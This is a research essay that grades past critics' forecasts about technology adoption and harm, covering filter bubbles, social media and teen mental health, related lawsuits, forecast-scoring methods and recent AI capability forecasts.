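Sunstein had feared that people would choose only news they agreed with. In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), the political organizer Eli Pariser argued that companies would make this choice for them. Google and Facebook use each person's past clicks to guess what that person wants, then show more of it and less of everything else. In his best-known example, two friends searched for "BP" during the 2010 oil spill, and one got investment information while the other got news of the spill. Pariser expected everyone to end up in a separate world of information without knowing what they were missing.

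The filtering is real, but early measurements suggested it was mild. In 2015 Facebook researchers Eytan Bakshy, Solomon Messing and Lada Adamic studied 10 million American users who had stated their politics. Facebook's ranking removed about 5 percent of the opposing news shared by conservatives' friends and about 8 percent of that shared by liberals' friends. Users' choice of friends reduced their exposure to opposing news more than the ranking did.

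During the 2020 US election, academics and Meta, Facebook's parent company, ran experiments on users' feeds. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues found that the median Facebook user got about half of their content from politically like-minded sources and about 15 percent from opposing ones. For three months, they cut like-minded content by about a third for a randomly chosen part of a sample of 23,000 users. The cut did not noticeably change any of eight measures of political attitudes.

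In a second experiment, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the ranked feed on Facebook and Instagram with one that showed the newest posts first, again for three months. People spent less time on the platforms, but they did not become less polarized or better informed. They also saw more material from untrustworthy sources, so the algorithm had been reducing their exposure to it.

These results count against a strong, fast effect, but Pariser was describing a slow one. The experiments lasted only three months, while some participants had been using Facebook for ten years or more, and they changed only the participants' feeds, not everyone else's. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues later pointed out that Meta had also taken emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the standard feed was less harmful than usual during the study.

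Experiments on X, formerly Twitter, show that ranking can affect opinions. Germain Gauthier and colleagues found that turning the algorithmic feed on moved users' political views to the right, but turning it off did not move them back, partly because people kept following accounts that the algorithm had introduced them to. That may help explain the weak results from 2020. In a 2025 study, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts up or down the feeds of about 1,250 users for ten days. Users who saw more of these posts felt about two points colder toward the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw fewer felt about two points warmer. This is a different problem from feeds hiding opposing posts, because people can see many posts from the other side and dislike it more.

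We therefore score Pariser's claim that algorithms would cut people off from opposing views as "occurred in weaker form". It is unresolved whether seeing fewer opposing views has damaged democratic debate.

### Twenge and Haidt on teenagers

In 2017 the psychologist Jean Twenge asked in *The Atlantic* whether smartphones had destroyed a generation. She argued that phones replaced sleep and time with friends, and that much of the decline in American teenagers' mental health could be traced to them. Her figures implied large effects. Teenagers who spent three or more hours a day on electronic devices were 35 percent more likely to have a risk factor for suicide, and eighth graders who used social media heavily had a 27 percent higher risk of depression.

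Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, extended the argument in *The Anxious Generation* (2024). He claimed that childhood based on phones replaced childhood based on play between 2010 and 2015, and that this was a major cause of rising mental illness among adolescents in many countries. He said phones do harm through lost time with friends, lost sleep, fragmented attention and addiction. He wanted no social media before age 16.

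Like Putnam on television, Twenge and Haidt were explaining a change that had already started, so we should judge them on whether they have the cause right. The change is large. The number of Americans aged 18 to 23 who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose by 83 percent between 2008 and 2018. Some other measures are less reliable. Adriana Corredor-Waldron and Janet Currie found that changes in screening and record-keeping explained much of a rise in suicide-related hospital visits by young people in New Jersey.

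Researchers first argued about correlations. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analyzed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that use of digital technology explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being, not much more than eating potatoes did. Twenge, Haidt and colleagues replied that the analysis had combined social media with television and computer use, and girls with boys. They found correlations of up to about 0.2 when they looked only at girls and social media. A correlation of 0.2 would explain 4 percent of the variation (0.2²), ten times Orben and Przybylski's figure.

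Neither figure shows what causes what. The psychologist Candice Odgers objected in a review of Haidt's book that young people who are already struggling may use social media more. Jason Nagata and colleagues tested this in 2025 using data on nearly 12,000 American children followed from age 9 or 10. When a child's social media use rose above its usual level, depressive symptoms tended to be higher a year later, but a rise in symptoms did not predict more use. This weakens Odgers's objection, although something else, such as trouble at school, could still have caused both the heavier use and the symptoms.

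### Facebook's arrival at colleges

The best causal evidence comes from Facebook's early years, when it admitted colleges one group at a time. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) used this staggered rollout much as Gentzkow had used television's. It combined the dates Facebook reached 775 American colleges with seventeen waves of a national student health survey.

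Facebook's arrival raised an index of students' poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th to about the 53rd percentile. The effect is equivalent to the share of students with depression rising from 25 to 27 percent, and is about 22 percent as large as the effect of losing a job. The students most at risk of mental illness suffered most, and more of them took antidepressants.

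Braghieri and colleagues think the reason was that students compared themselves unfavorably with other students. The effect was larger for students who lived off campus, had less money or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority. After Facebook arrived, students also believed that their peers drank more, which fits the party photographs they were seeing. Their beliefs about their peers' use of other drugs did not change.

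These results support the claim that social media can harm young people, but they don't support everything Twenge and Haidt say about how it does so. The students were adults using computers, mostly before the first iPhone. Braghieri and colleagues found no significant evidence that Facebook caused harm by disrupting students' time or attention. They also calculated that Facebook could account for about 24 percent of the rise in severe depression among college students over two decades, but only under what they call relatively strong assumptions. One assumption is that the effect persists beyond the two and a half years, at most, over which they measured it, but in the Pittsburgh study of early internet users, most of the apparent harm had faded within about three years.

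### Paying people to quit

Experiments in which people give up social media have found effects of a similar size. Before the 2018 US midterm elections, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a random group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. This freed about an hour a day and improved their well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. They also became less polarized on political issues but knew less about the news. The main sample included only people who used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day and would deactivate their accounts for $102 or less, so it may have missed the people most attached to Facebook.

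In 2025 Allcott and colleagues reported a much larger experiment with about 35,000 people, in which some stayed off Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the 2020 election. Their emotional state improved by 0.06 standard deviations without Facebook and 0.04 without Instagram. Young women gained the most from staying off Instagram, which fits Haidt's emphasis on girls.

Not everyone accepts that such experiments show harm. Christopher Ferguson combined 27 of them in 2024 and found an average effect that he could not distinguish from zero. Haidt and Zach Rausch replied that many had lasted a week or less, so people had time to miss their phones but not to benefit.

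Haidt's more important objection is that experiments on individuals could understate the harm. A teenager who quits alone loses touch with friends who are still online, but a class that quits together might start meeting in person. The college study avoids this problem because Facebook reached entire campuses at once, and its estimate was about the same size as those from the experiments. That suggests the average effect is modest, at least for adults. Few experiments have included children aged 10 to 15, who matter most to Haidt's argument.

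### Australia's age limit

A national ban could test Haidt's idea on a whole age group. Since December 10, 2025, Australia has required large platforms to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from having accounts, but most of those teenagers have stayed on social media so far.

Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) describes a study in the *British Medical Journal* that surveyed 408 adolescents before the ban and three months after it began. More than 85 percent of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms. Between 15 and 19 percent used fake accounts, and others borrowed accounts from friends or family. Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds but stayed level among those aged 12 and 13.

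Other surveys found similar results. Reuters' *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026) reports that the share of children with accounts fell from 52 to 42 percent. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) covers a smaller study of 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15, surveyed in July 2026. Fifty-seven had lost an account, but 105 had kept or created at least one. Their daily use was similar to that of a group surveyed in 2024.

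These studies show that the law has been weakly enforced. They provide little evidence about how quitting affects mental health, because hardly anyone has quit.

The samples are also too small. Suppose the ban had taken every teenager off social media and improved well-being by 0.06 standard deviations, as leaving Facebook did for adults. Researchers comparing two groups would need about 4,400 teenagers in each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this effect (2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.06²).

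Some evidence supports starting social media later. *Delaying children’s first use of social media may protect mental health* (Gilbert, 2026) describes research suggesting that parents, schools and the age of first use may matter as much as restrictions on access. It is still unclear how much a national limit would help.

### What the courts have decided

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. Hers was the first case to reach trial out of thousands in which people, school districts and governments accuse the companies of addicting children, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026). The judge refused to overturn the verdict in June. Meta appealed in July, according to the Associated Press's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

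The jury answered a different question from the one researchers ask. Jurors in a civil case decide whether a company's conduct was more likely than not a substantial cause of one person's injury. Social media could have badly harmed this woman even if its average effect on teenagers is tiny. It could also harm many teenagers without any company having been negligent. The jury also didn't have to decide why depression rose across the country.

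Settlements are even weaker evidence, because a company may pay to avoid the risk of a trial. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports that Meta's agreement with 47 states ended a federal trial about a week after it began. The company also promised safety features, including limits on daily use. A second Los Angeles case also ended without a verdict. Meta settled in October, and Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reports that Snap settled on November 2.

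Two New Mexico orders against Meta are easy to confuse. The one described in CBS News' *New Mexico court orders Meta and Instagram to pay $567M* concerns harm to young people. The other, a $25 billion penalty from October, was for misleading users about privacy and hate speech, so it has no bearing on mental health.

Lawsuits can add to the scientific evidence by making companies' own research public. Court filings from November 2025 describe a Meta study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The plaintiffs say Meta suppressed the result, and Meta says it stopped the work because the method was flawed. The result is consistent with Allcott's experiments, but outsiders would need the full data to judge it.

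### Grading the mental health claims

The claim that social media harms young people's mental health gets the verdict "occurred in weaker form". The college study, the experiments and Nagata's research all suggest some harm, but the measured effects are smaller than Twenge's comparisons of heavy and light users implied. The evidence on younger teenagers is weaker, and better studies of them could change this verdict in either direction.

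The larger claim, that phones and social media are a major cause of the rise in adolescent mental illness, is unresolved. A quarter of the rise would arguably count as major, but that estimate applies to college students and depends on strong assumptions. In late 2023, a US National Academies committee concluded that research had not shown that social media changed adolescent health across the population. Studies since then have strengthened the case for some harm but have not established how much of the rise it explains.

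| Claim | Who made it | Kind | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The iPhone will not win a significant market share | Ballmer, 2007 | Adoption | Did not occur |
| Facebook will lose 80% of its users by 2017 | Cannarella and Spechler, 2014 | Adoption | Did not occur |
| Virtual reality is too far from the mainstream for many Americans | Mernit, 2007–08 | Adoption | Occurred, as of 2020 |
| Being constantly online distracts people | Carr, 2008 and 2010 | Harm | Occurred in weaker form |
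| It lastingly weakens their ability to concentrate | Carr, 2008 and 2010 | Harm | Unresolved |
| Algorithms cut people off from opposing views | Pariser, 2011 | Harm | Occurred in weaker form |
| The missing views damage democratic debate | Pariser, 2011 | Harm | Unresolved |
| Social media harms young people's mental health | Twenge, 2017; Haidt, 2024 | Harm | Occurred in weaker form |
| Phones and social media are a major cause of the rise in adolescent mental illness | Twenge, 2017; Haidt, 2024 | Harm | Unresolved |

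## Were the critics more accurate about harm than about adoption?

Critics were more accurate about harm than about adoption only if a forecast counts as correct when the harm was much smaller than predicted. In the tables on older technologies, television, the internet and social media, 14 of the critics' adoption claims and 31 of their harm claims received one of the four verdicts.

| Technologies | Adoption: occurred | Adoption: did not occur | Harm: occurred | Harm: weaker form | Harm: did not occur | Harm: unresolved |
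| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older technologies | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Television | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Internet | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Social media and smartphones | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 4 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 11 |

The comparison excludes Sarnoff's forecast about television because he was promoting it. It also excludes Metcalfe's prediction that the internet would collapse, which was about capability, and Krugman's comparison of the internet to the fax machine, in which he denied a benefit. Neither was a forecast of adoption or harm. Sclove's claim was about the harm that would follow if the internet spread, and it counts as a harm claim because the internet did spread.

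The critics were more accurate about harm than about adoption only if harm claims that came true in weaker form count as correct. Four of the 14 adoption claims came true (29 percent). Of the 20 resolved harm claims, 15 came true at least in weaker form (75 percent), but only 5 came true at the claimed size (25 percent), slightly below the adoption score. The critics' usual mistake about harm was to exaggerate a real effect.

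The graded texts are well known and were picked by hand, so the scores don't estimate how often critics in general are right. The scores also depend heavily on a few entries. Sale alone predicted three of the five harms that did not occur, and without him the harm scores would be 88 and 29 percent. Two of the five full successes, on coffee-house gossip and online harassment, described things that were already happening. Without those two, the scores would be 72 and 17 percent.

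The lenient count also favors harm claims, because no adoption claim received partial credit. Ballmer's figure for the iPhone was right for about two years, and Stoll's doubts about electronic books held for about a decade. Counting both as partly right would raise the adoption score to 43 percent. Harm would still lead on the lenient count, but by 32 points instead of 46.

### Stoll and others who made both kinds of claim

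Comparing claims by the same author removes any difference in talent between critics. Stoll's *Newsweek* essay is the best case, with five graded adoption claims and three graded harm claims. Two of the adoption claims came true, a score of 40 percent. One harm occurred, one occurred in weaker form and one did not occur, so he scores 67 percent on harm if the weaker form counts and 33 percent if it does not. The stricter rule reverses the order, as it does for the critics as a group, but with only eight claims, one changed verdict could reverse it again.

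The 1995 Blog's *Re-reading Clifford Stoll’s 1995 Internet predictions* (2018) also quotes his book *Silicon Snake Oil* as reassuring readers that "simple obscurity" and the high cost of finding information would protect their privacy. He was badly wrong because he assumed that the costs and limits of 1995 would last, the same mistake he made about online shopping. The quotation can't go into the count, because the blog chose its examples for how poorly they had aged, but it shows that an author known for warnings can also miss a hazard.

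In one passage, Stoll was more accurate about adoption than about harm. Elon University's *More from Clifford Stoll* quotes his doubt that "minions working from home" would replace offices, and his warning that a lack of meetings isolates workers and makes them less loyal. Offices survived, though working from home became common. His warning about loyalty looks less accurate. In a randomized trial by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues at the Chinese travel company Trip.com, letting staff work from home two days a week cut resignations by a third. Full-time remote work, which is closer to what Stoll had in mind, might have a different effect.

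Most of Stoll's claims about both adoption and harm came from a belief that people need each other's company. He thought online commerce would struggle because it lacked salespeople, as Elon University records, and that networks would isolate their users. This belief led him to be right about teachers but wrong about shopping. It also made his claims hard to reconcile, because if people valued company enough to stay off the network, it could not isolate many of them.

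Only two other sources made claims about both adoption and harm. The 1889 editorial was wrong that cities were giving up the telephone, and its warning about dangerous wires is unresolved. Yandell Henderson was right about both the adoption and the harm of leaded gasoline, but he had predicted that nearly everyone would use it. His harm claim depended on that forecast, because a slow poison in a product that few people bought would have done little damage.

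### Why did Wise find that effects were harder to forecast?

Wise found that predictions of technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of technological changes. In the strict count, harm forecasts were also slightly less accurate than adoption forecasts, at 25 percent and 29 percent, so only the lenient count conflicts with Wise. Differences in the samples, the wording of the claims or the people making them could explain the conflict.

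The samples differ most in which technologies they include. Wise's predictions covered technologies that never arrived. In the tables here, every technology spread widely except virtual reality, so almost anyone who predicted failure was bound to be wrong. Many products do fail, but the tables omit correct doubts about the Segway scooter, Google Glass and 3-D television. Adding six such doubts would raise the adoption score to 50 percent (10 of 20), and adding 26 would raise it to 75 percent (30 of 40). Someone looking for them could probably find 26 quickly. That sample wouldn't be fair either, but it shows how much the adoption score depends on the choice of technologies.

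Harm claims are also vaguer than adoption claims. Only Sale's three had a deadline, and all three failed. Of the other 17 resolved harm claims, 15 came true at least in a weaker form. This fits the idea that vague claims are more likely to be scored as correct, though one man's forecasts are thin evidence. Lenient grading has raised other forecasters' scores too. Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* reports that about 80 percent of the predictions in a 1901 book by H. G. Wells were "at least partly" right.

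Strict grading doesn't fully solve this problem. Postman never said how much less people would know about public affairs if they gave up print, so a grader has to infer the size of the predicted effect from the book's tone. A critic who writes dramatically is therefore more likely to get the weaker verdict than one who predicts the same effect calmly.

The two kinds of critic were also mostly different people. Nine sources made the 14 adoption claims, and only two of them, Stoll and the 1889 editorial, also warned of harm. The doubters were mostly engineers, executives and journalists, some of whom had a rival product to protect. Most of the harm critics were scholars and writers who began after the technology had spread, when they could watch people using it. This timing gave them an advantage even if harm is no easier to forecast than adoption. Stoll made both kinds of claim at the same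 time, and on the lenient count the gap between his two scores is 27 points, compared with 46 for the critics as a group. The smaller gap suggests that timing and authorship matter, but eight claims are too few to establish it.

The choice of technologies is the most convincing of these explanations, and vagueness probably accounts for much of the rest. Neither is a reason to think critics understand harm better than they understand markets.

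### Why a raw hit rate misleads

A hit rate means little unless it is compared with the hit rate of an uninformed forecaster. The standard example is John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps, who issued regular tornado forecasts for 18 regions of the country in 1884, 2,803 in all, according to the National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*. Finley claimed that 96.6 percent were correct, but a critic pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2 percent of the time, because tornadoes are so rare.

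*Use of the “Odds Ratio” for Diagnosing Forecast Skill* (Stephenson, 2000) shows that Finley did have skill. He predicted a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times. If he had issued the same number of warnings at random, about two would have been right. His success rate of 28 percent, though low, was therefore about 15 times what chance would produce.

Harm claims can have the opposite problem, since vague ones may come true for any widely used technology. Suppose a researcher collects 40 vague claims about a new device, such as that criminals will use it and that it will distract the young, and 24 of them (60 percent) come true. If 20 of the 40 would also have come true for any other widely used technology, such as the car or the telephone, then the critics' knowledge of this particular device gained them only four extra hits.

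A simple skill score makes the correction:

skill = (h − b) / (1 − b)

where h is the hit rate and b is the baseline, the rate that the same claims would achieve for any widely used technology. A score of 0 means no better than the baseline and 1 means perfect. Here it is (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.20. Even that could be luck. If each claim had an even chance of coming true, 24 or more out of 40 would do so about 13 percent of the time.

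Now suppose critics also made 40 precise adoption claims, and 12 came true. For a typical new product, only four would have. The critics' hit rate would be 30 percent, half their rate for harm, but their skill score would be (0.30 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or 0.22, which is slightly higher than their score for harm.

Some of the real claims have a high baseline. Stoll compared online forums to citizens band radio, "complete with handles, harassment, and anonymous threats". Harassment had already appeared on an older medium, so his full mark for that claim shows little insight specific to the internet. Sunstein's warning that people would choose news from their own side has a lower baseline, because it would make no sense for a refrigerator and little for a telephone. No one has worked out a baseline for all 31 harm claims, so nobody knows what skill score the 75 percent represents.

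Another approach is to rate each forecast's difficulty. In the Arb project on three science-fiction writers, graders used a scale from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems Fine*, was impressed that Asimov got about half right, because his forecasts were detailed and not obvious. Heinlein got closer to 35 percent right, including some safe predictions, such as that there would be no time travel. But the ratings are subjective, and Karnofsky disagreed when Arb lowered the difficulty of one of Clarke's predictions to 3.

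### Who collects old warnings?

Most people come across old warnings about technology in collections, and the people who compile them usually want to make a point. Pessimists Archive, a website that grew out of a history podcast, collects newspaper clippings about past "technophobia and moral panics". It calls looking back at old fears the best antidote to new ones, and says its supporters back it to encourage and defend technological progress.

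The clippings are useful historical sources, but they can't show how often warnings came true, because people collecting examples of panic have no reason to include accurate warnings, such as one about asbestos. Even so, Jason Feifer, who made the podcast with Louis Anslow, drew on their years of reading such material to argue in *The Washington Post* that "the track record for technological fear-mongering is not strong". Feifer (2018) allowed that fears about screens and social media might turn out to be justified. The investor Marc Andreessen was less cautious. In an endorsement quoted by Pessimists Archive, he says its history makes the pattern of panics "vividly clear".

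Quillette's *The Fallacy of Techno-Optimism* (2019) objects that such analogies shut down debate about the merits of a new idea. Enthusiasts sometimes choose critics who are easy to mock. According to Griffith Review's *Gutenberg babble*, defenders of the internet and social media in the late 2000s and early 2010s liked to cite Johannes Trithemius, an abbot who wrote a treatise in praise of scribes in 1492 and then had it printed. His inconsistency has no bearing on whether printing did harm.

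Admirers of critics select in the other direction. Quartz's *In 1995, this astronomer predicted the Internet’s greatest failure* quotes Stoll on harassment and unfiltered data and calls him 20 years ahead of his time. It treats his doubts about online payments as a problem that engineers later solved. The 1995 Blog's *22 years after, ‘Newsweek’ takes red pen to flawed Internet column* (2017) describes how *Newsweek*, which had published the essay, marked up the same text in red pen that year. Someone who read only the Quartz article would form the opposite view of Stoll from someone who saw only *Newsweek*'s markup.

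An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose critics issue 100 warnings and half come true. One collector keeps 25 of the false warnings and 5 of the true ones, while an admirer keeps 25 true and 5 false. The first collection has a hit rate of 17 percent and the second 83 percent, though every quotation in both is genuine.

The same process may have shaped the texts graded here. People still quote Ballmer and Warner because they were wrong, but they still read Postman partly because many think he was right. If people who doubted adoption become famous for their failures and harm critics for their apparent successes, a sample of famous texts will make harm claims look more accurate even if critics forecast adoption and harm equally well. This alone could produce the gap in the lenient count.

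### Do forgotten panics count as false alarms?

A fear may have had some basis even if nobody holds it any more. The psychologist Amy Orben gives a reason to think so in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020). She argues that worries about new media follow a four-stage cycle, which she names after Sisyphus, the Greek king condemned to push the same boulder uphill forever.

The cycle begins when a technology becomes popular and people connect it with a problem that already troubles them, such as youth violence. Politicians take up the worry, which wins them attention, and ask scientists for answers. The scientists have little theory to carry over from earlier technologies, so they start again with broad questions, such as whether smartphones harm children. Before they can give useful answers, a newer technology appears and people start worrying about that instead.

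In 1941, the pediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the hundreds of children she studied were severely addicted to radio and movie crime dramas. She compared their listening to a chronic alcoholic's drinking. She also found that children who consumed more of these dramas were more nervous and slept worse, but nervous children may have been more drawn to crime dramas.

In Orben's account, people stopped worrying about radio, comic books and television because they turned to something newer, not because evidence had settled their worries. Preston's warning is therefore unresolved, and the fact that hardly anyone worries about radio now doesn't make it a false alarm. Economists measured television's effects on voting and test scores decades after the public argument had peaked, and some of the harms they found were real.

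These worries may recur because people fear whatever is new, or because each new medium really does have some of the same effects, such as taking time from sleep and play. Children in the Canadian town with television did lose some of both. Orben chose examples that fit the cycle, mostly media used by children, and did not sample all technology worries. Some worries ended because scientists settled the question, as with radium paint.

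### Graders who know how the story ended

Everyone who grades an old forecast already knows what happened, which can distort the grade. *Hindsight Bias* (2012), a review by the psychologists Neal Roese and Kathleen Vohs, describes the problem as an inability to recapture the uncertainty people felt before an event.

In a 1975 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff had people read about unfamiliar events and told some of them the outcome. Those people rated the outcome as more likely, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful replication, with 890 participants and an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and two failed ones, from 2024 and 2025. The wider literature makes hindsight bias hard to dismiss, but its size in any particular grading exercise is uncertain.

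Hindsight can't change how many households owned a television, so it should affect adoption verdicts less than harm verdicts. It matters more when graders interpret vague claims or judge how difficult a forecast was. It makes Stoll look wiser about harm and more foolish about adoption. A reader who has used Twitter will easily recognize it in his complaint that "when most everyone shouts, few listen". The same reader may find his doubts about online shopping absurd, although Amazon did not open to the public until five months after the essay.

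Graders with a stake in the result are worse still. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports that Kurzweil graded 108 of his own predictions from one book and rated 89 "entirely correct" and 13 "essentially correct", or 94 percent in total. Outside volunteers graded the same book for the project *Assessing Kurzweil* and found slightly more than 10 percent of his predictions impossible to decide. The project's write-up called him an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment".

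### What would a better study look like?

A fair study would choose technologies before choosing critics. Researchers could take the products shown at a trade fair in a randomly selected year, so that the list included failures in their natural proportion. They would then randomly sample articles, speeches and books that discussed each product in its first few years, and record every forecast in them.

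Part of this work has already been done for the internet. Elon University has a database of more than 4,000 predictions made between 1990 and 1995 by about a thousand people in nearly 500 publications. Its compilers deliberately left the predictions ungraded. *Understanding Search Fields in the Early ’90s Predictions Database* lists topics that include "Number of Users" and "Shopping", which would hold many adoption claims, and "Social Withdrawal/Addiction" and "Privacy/Surveillance", which would hold many harm claims. But the team began by searching for 200 well-known internet personalities, and Bill Gates and Negroponte are slightly over-represented. The database also covers only one technology, which succeeded.

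The researchers would have to report how many claims of each kind they discarded as too vague. The share discarded can vary widely. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins kept 761 of 769 forecasts from 17 documents, whereas Book and Frontani thought most press predictions about the internet were impossible to measure. If the study discarded a tenth of the adoption claims and two-thirds of the harm claims, the two hit rates would cover very different shares of the critics' claims.

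Graders should not know who made a claim. One person could rewrite each claim in neutral words and remove the names of the author and publication. A second would write a test for the claim before seeing any outcome data, stating the population, the time frame and how large an effect would count, as Orben recommends for research on new media. A third would apply the test. *Assessing Kurzweil* is a useful model for that last step because each of its nine volunteers received 172 separate statements in a different random order. Some graders would still recognize famous lines, so the researchers should repeat the count without the claims that anyone recognized.

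The graders should also receive decoys, which apply the same warning to a different technology of about the same popularity. The share of decoys that came true would be the baseline for the skill score.

Each critic's claim also needs to be compared with an optimistic forecast about the same technology, made in the same year and about equally specific. Stoll could be paired with Negroponte, for example, and de Forest with Sarnoff. If three-quarters of the promised benefits also arrived in weaker form, the critics' 75 percent would show only that successful technologies have many effects, good and bad, and that a vague forecast of either kind will usually match one of them.

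The study would need far more than 31 harm claims. To have an 80 percent chance of telling a true hit rate of 60 percent from one of 50 percent, researchers would need about 385 resolved claims of each kind (7.84 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.1²). They would need more if many claims came from the same authors, because one person's forecasts tend to succeed or fail together. Language models could do much of the reading cheaply. But Spicer tested the method on an article that stated its predictions fairly openly, and was unsure whether it would work on texts that only imply them. Warnings of harm are often implied, so people would have to check a random sample of the texts for warnings the models missed.

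## How do forecasts about AI score when divided the same way?

Many forecasts about AI concern abilities that no system had when the forecaster was writing. Such capability claims were rare among the older forecasts, so they need separate treatment here. Television's best-known critics, for example, wrote about a machine that most homes already had. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, similarly separates capability, deployment and the transformation of society. It cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor.

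Sarma and colleagues also complain that the field has few forecasts old enough to check. Two reviews have begun to fill that gap, mostly for forecasts of capability.

### What AI would be able to do

In 2022, a forecasting tournament asked 169 people 172 questions about threats to humanity. Some were experts on the subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the first 38 questions to resolve. Four of these were about AI, and the table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

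| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If each row counts as a yes-or-no event, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. Answering "50 percent" every time would have earned a better score of 0.25. Four questions are very few, but these forecasters did not doubt technology in general. They greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air by 2024, and they expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper than it was.

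The second review is by Benjamin Todd, a writer who argued in March 2025 that AI might match human abilities by 2030. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. The advances they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

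Todd's own forecasts were also too low. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. He also forecast a score of 23 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53 percent by the end of 2025. He did better at forecasting how long a software task AI agents could complete 80 percent of the time. He expected six hours by the end of 2026, while most forecasters expected three, which AI reached in April.

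The largest miss was about research mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

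Todd attributes his errors partly to thinking of exponential progress as linear. He had treated a rise from 2 to 4 percent as equivalent to a rise from 10 to 12, but when progress is exponential it is equivalent to a rise from 10 to 20. He also could not tell in early 2025 whether the previous year's faster progress would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one.

Todd, who had argued for fast progress, chose which forecasts to review and reached a conclusion that suits his position. The tournament's results support the same conclusion and don't have that weakness, because its organizers fixed the questions in 2022.

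### Marcus's five limits

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is a closer match for critics like Stoll and Ballmer than the superforecasters are. In 2022 he published an open letter to Elon Musk listing five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029: watch a film and explain accurately what was going on, reliably answer questions about a novel, cook competently in an arbitrary kitchen, reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description, and turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. Unlike most sceptics, Marcus offered to bet on his predictions, and he proposed a stake of $100,000.

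The claim about proofs has already failed. In 2026 Anthropic published a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of AI agents wrote in 11 days under one researcher. The claim's word "arbitrary" sets a demanding standard, but that proof is among the hardest in the literature. The cooking claim looks safer because robots still lag behind software. Current models can do much of what the other three claims describe, and the verdict will depend on how strictly a grader reads "accurately", "reliably" and "bug-free". The four remaining claims stay unresolved until 2029.

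Marcus did worse with a quicker judgement. Todd reports that in July 2025, when Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, forecast AI's mathematical breakthroughs, Marcus called the idea "pure fantasy". Other lists of AI's limits have become outdated just as quickly. *hurtling through 2026* (2026), a blog post, scores ten predictions of what AI would not do by the end of that year. One was that AI, without special help, would not play a game like Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old, but by June a model had finished such a game in about 50 hours.

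### Revenue, use at work and the case for slow change

Forecasts of adoption were also too low, though by less. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd found that the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the true figure was 5.7 percent. Even *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, put the largest AI company's annual revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Todd may have been too optimistic only about revenue, with a median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year.

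In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a careful case that AI will change society slowly. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products, and argue that each has its own limit on how fast it can happen. They expect transformative effects on the economy and society to take decades.

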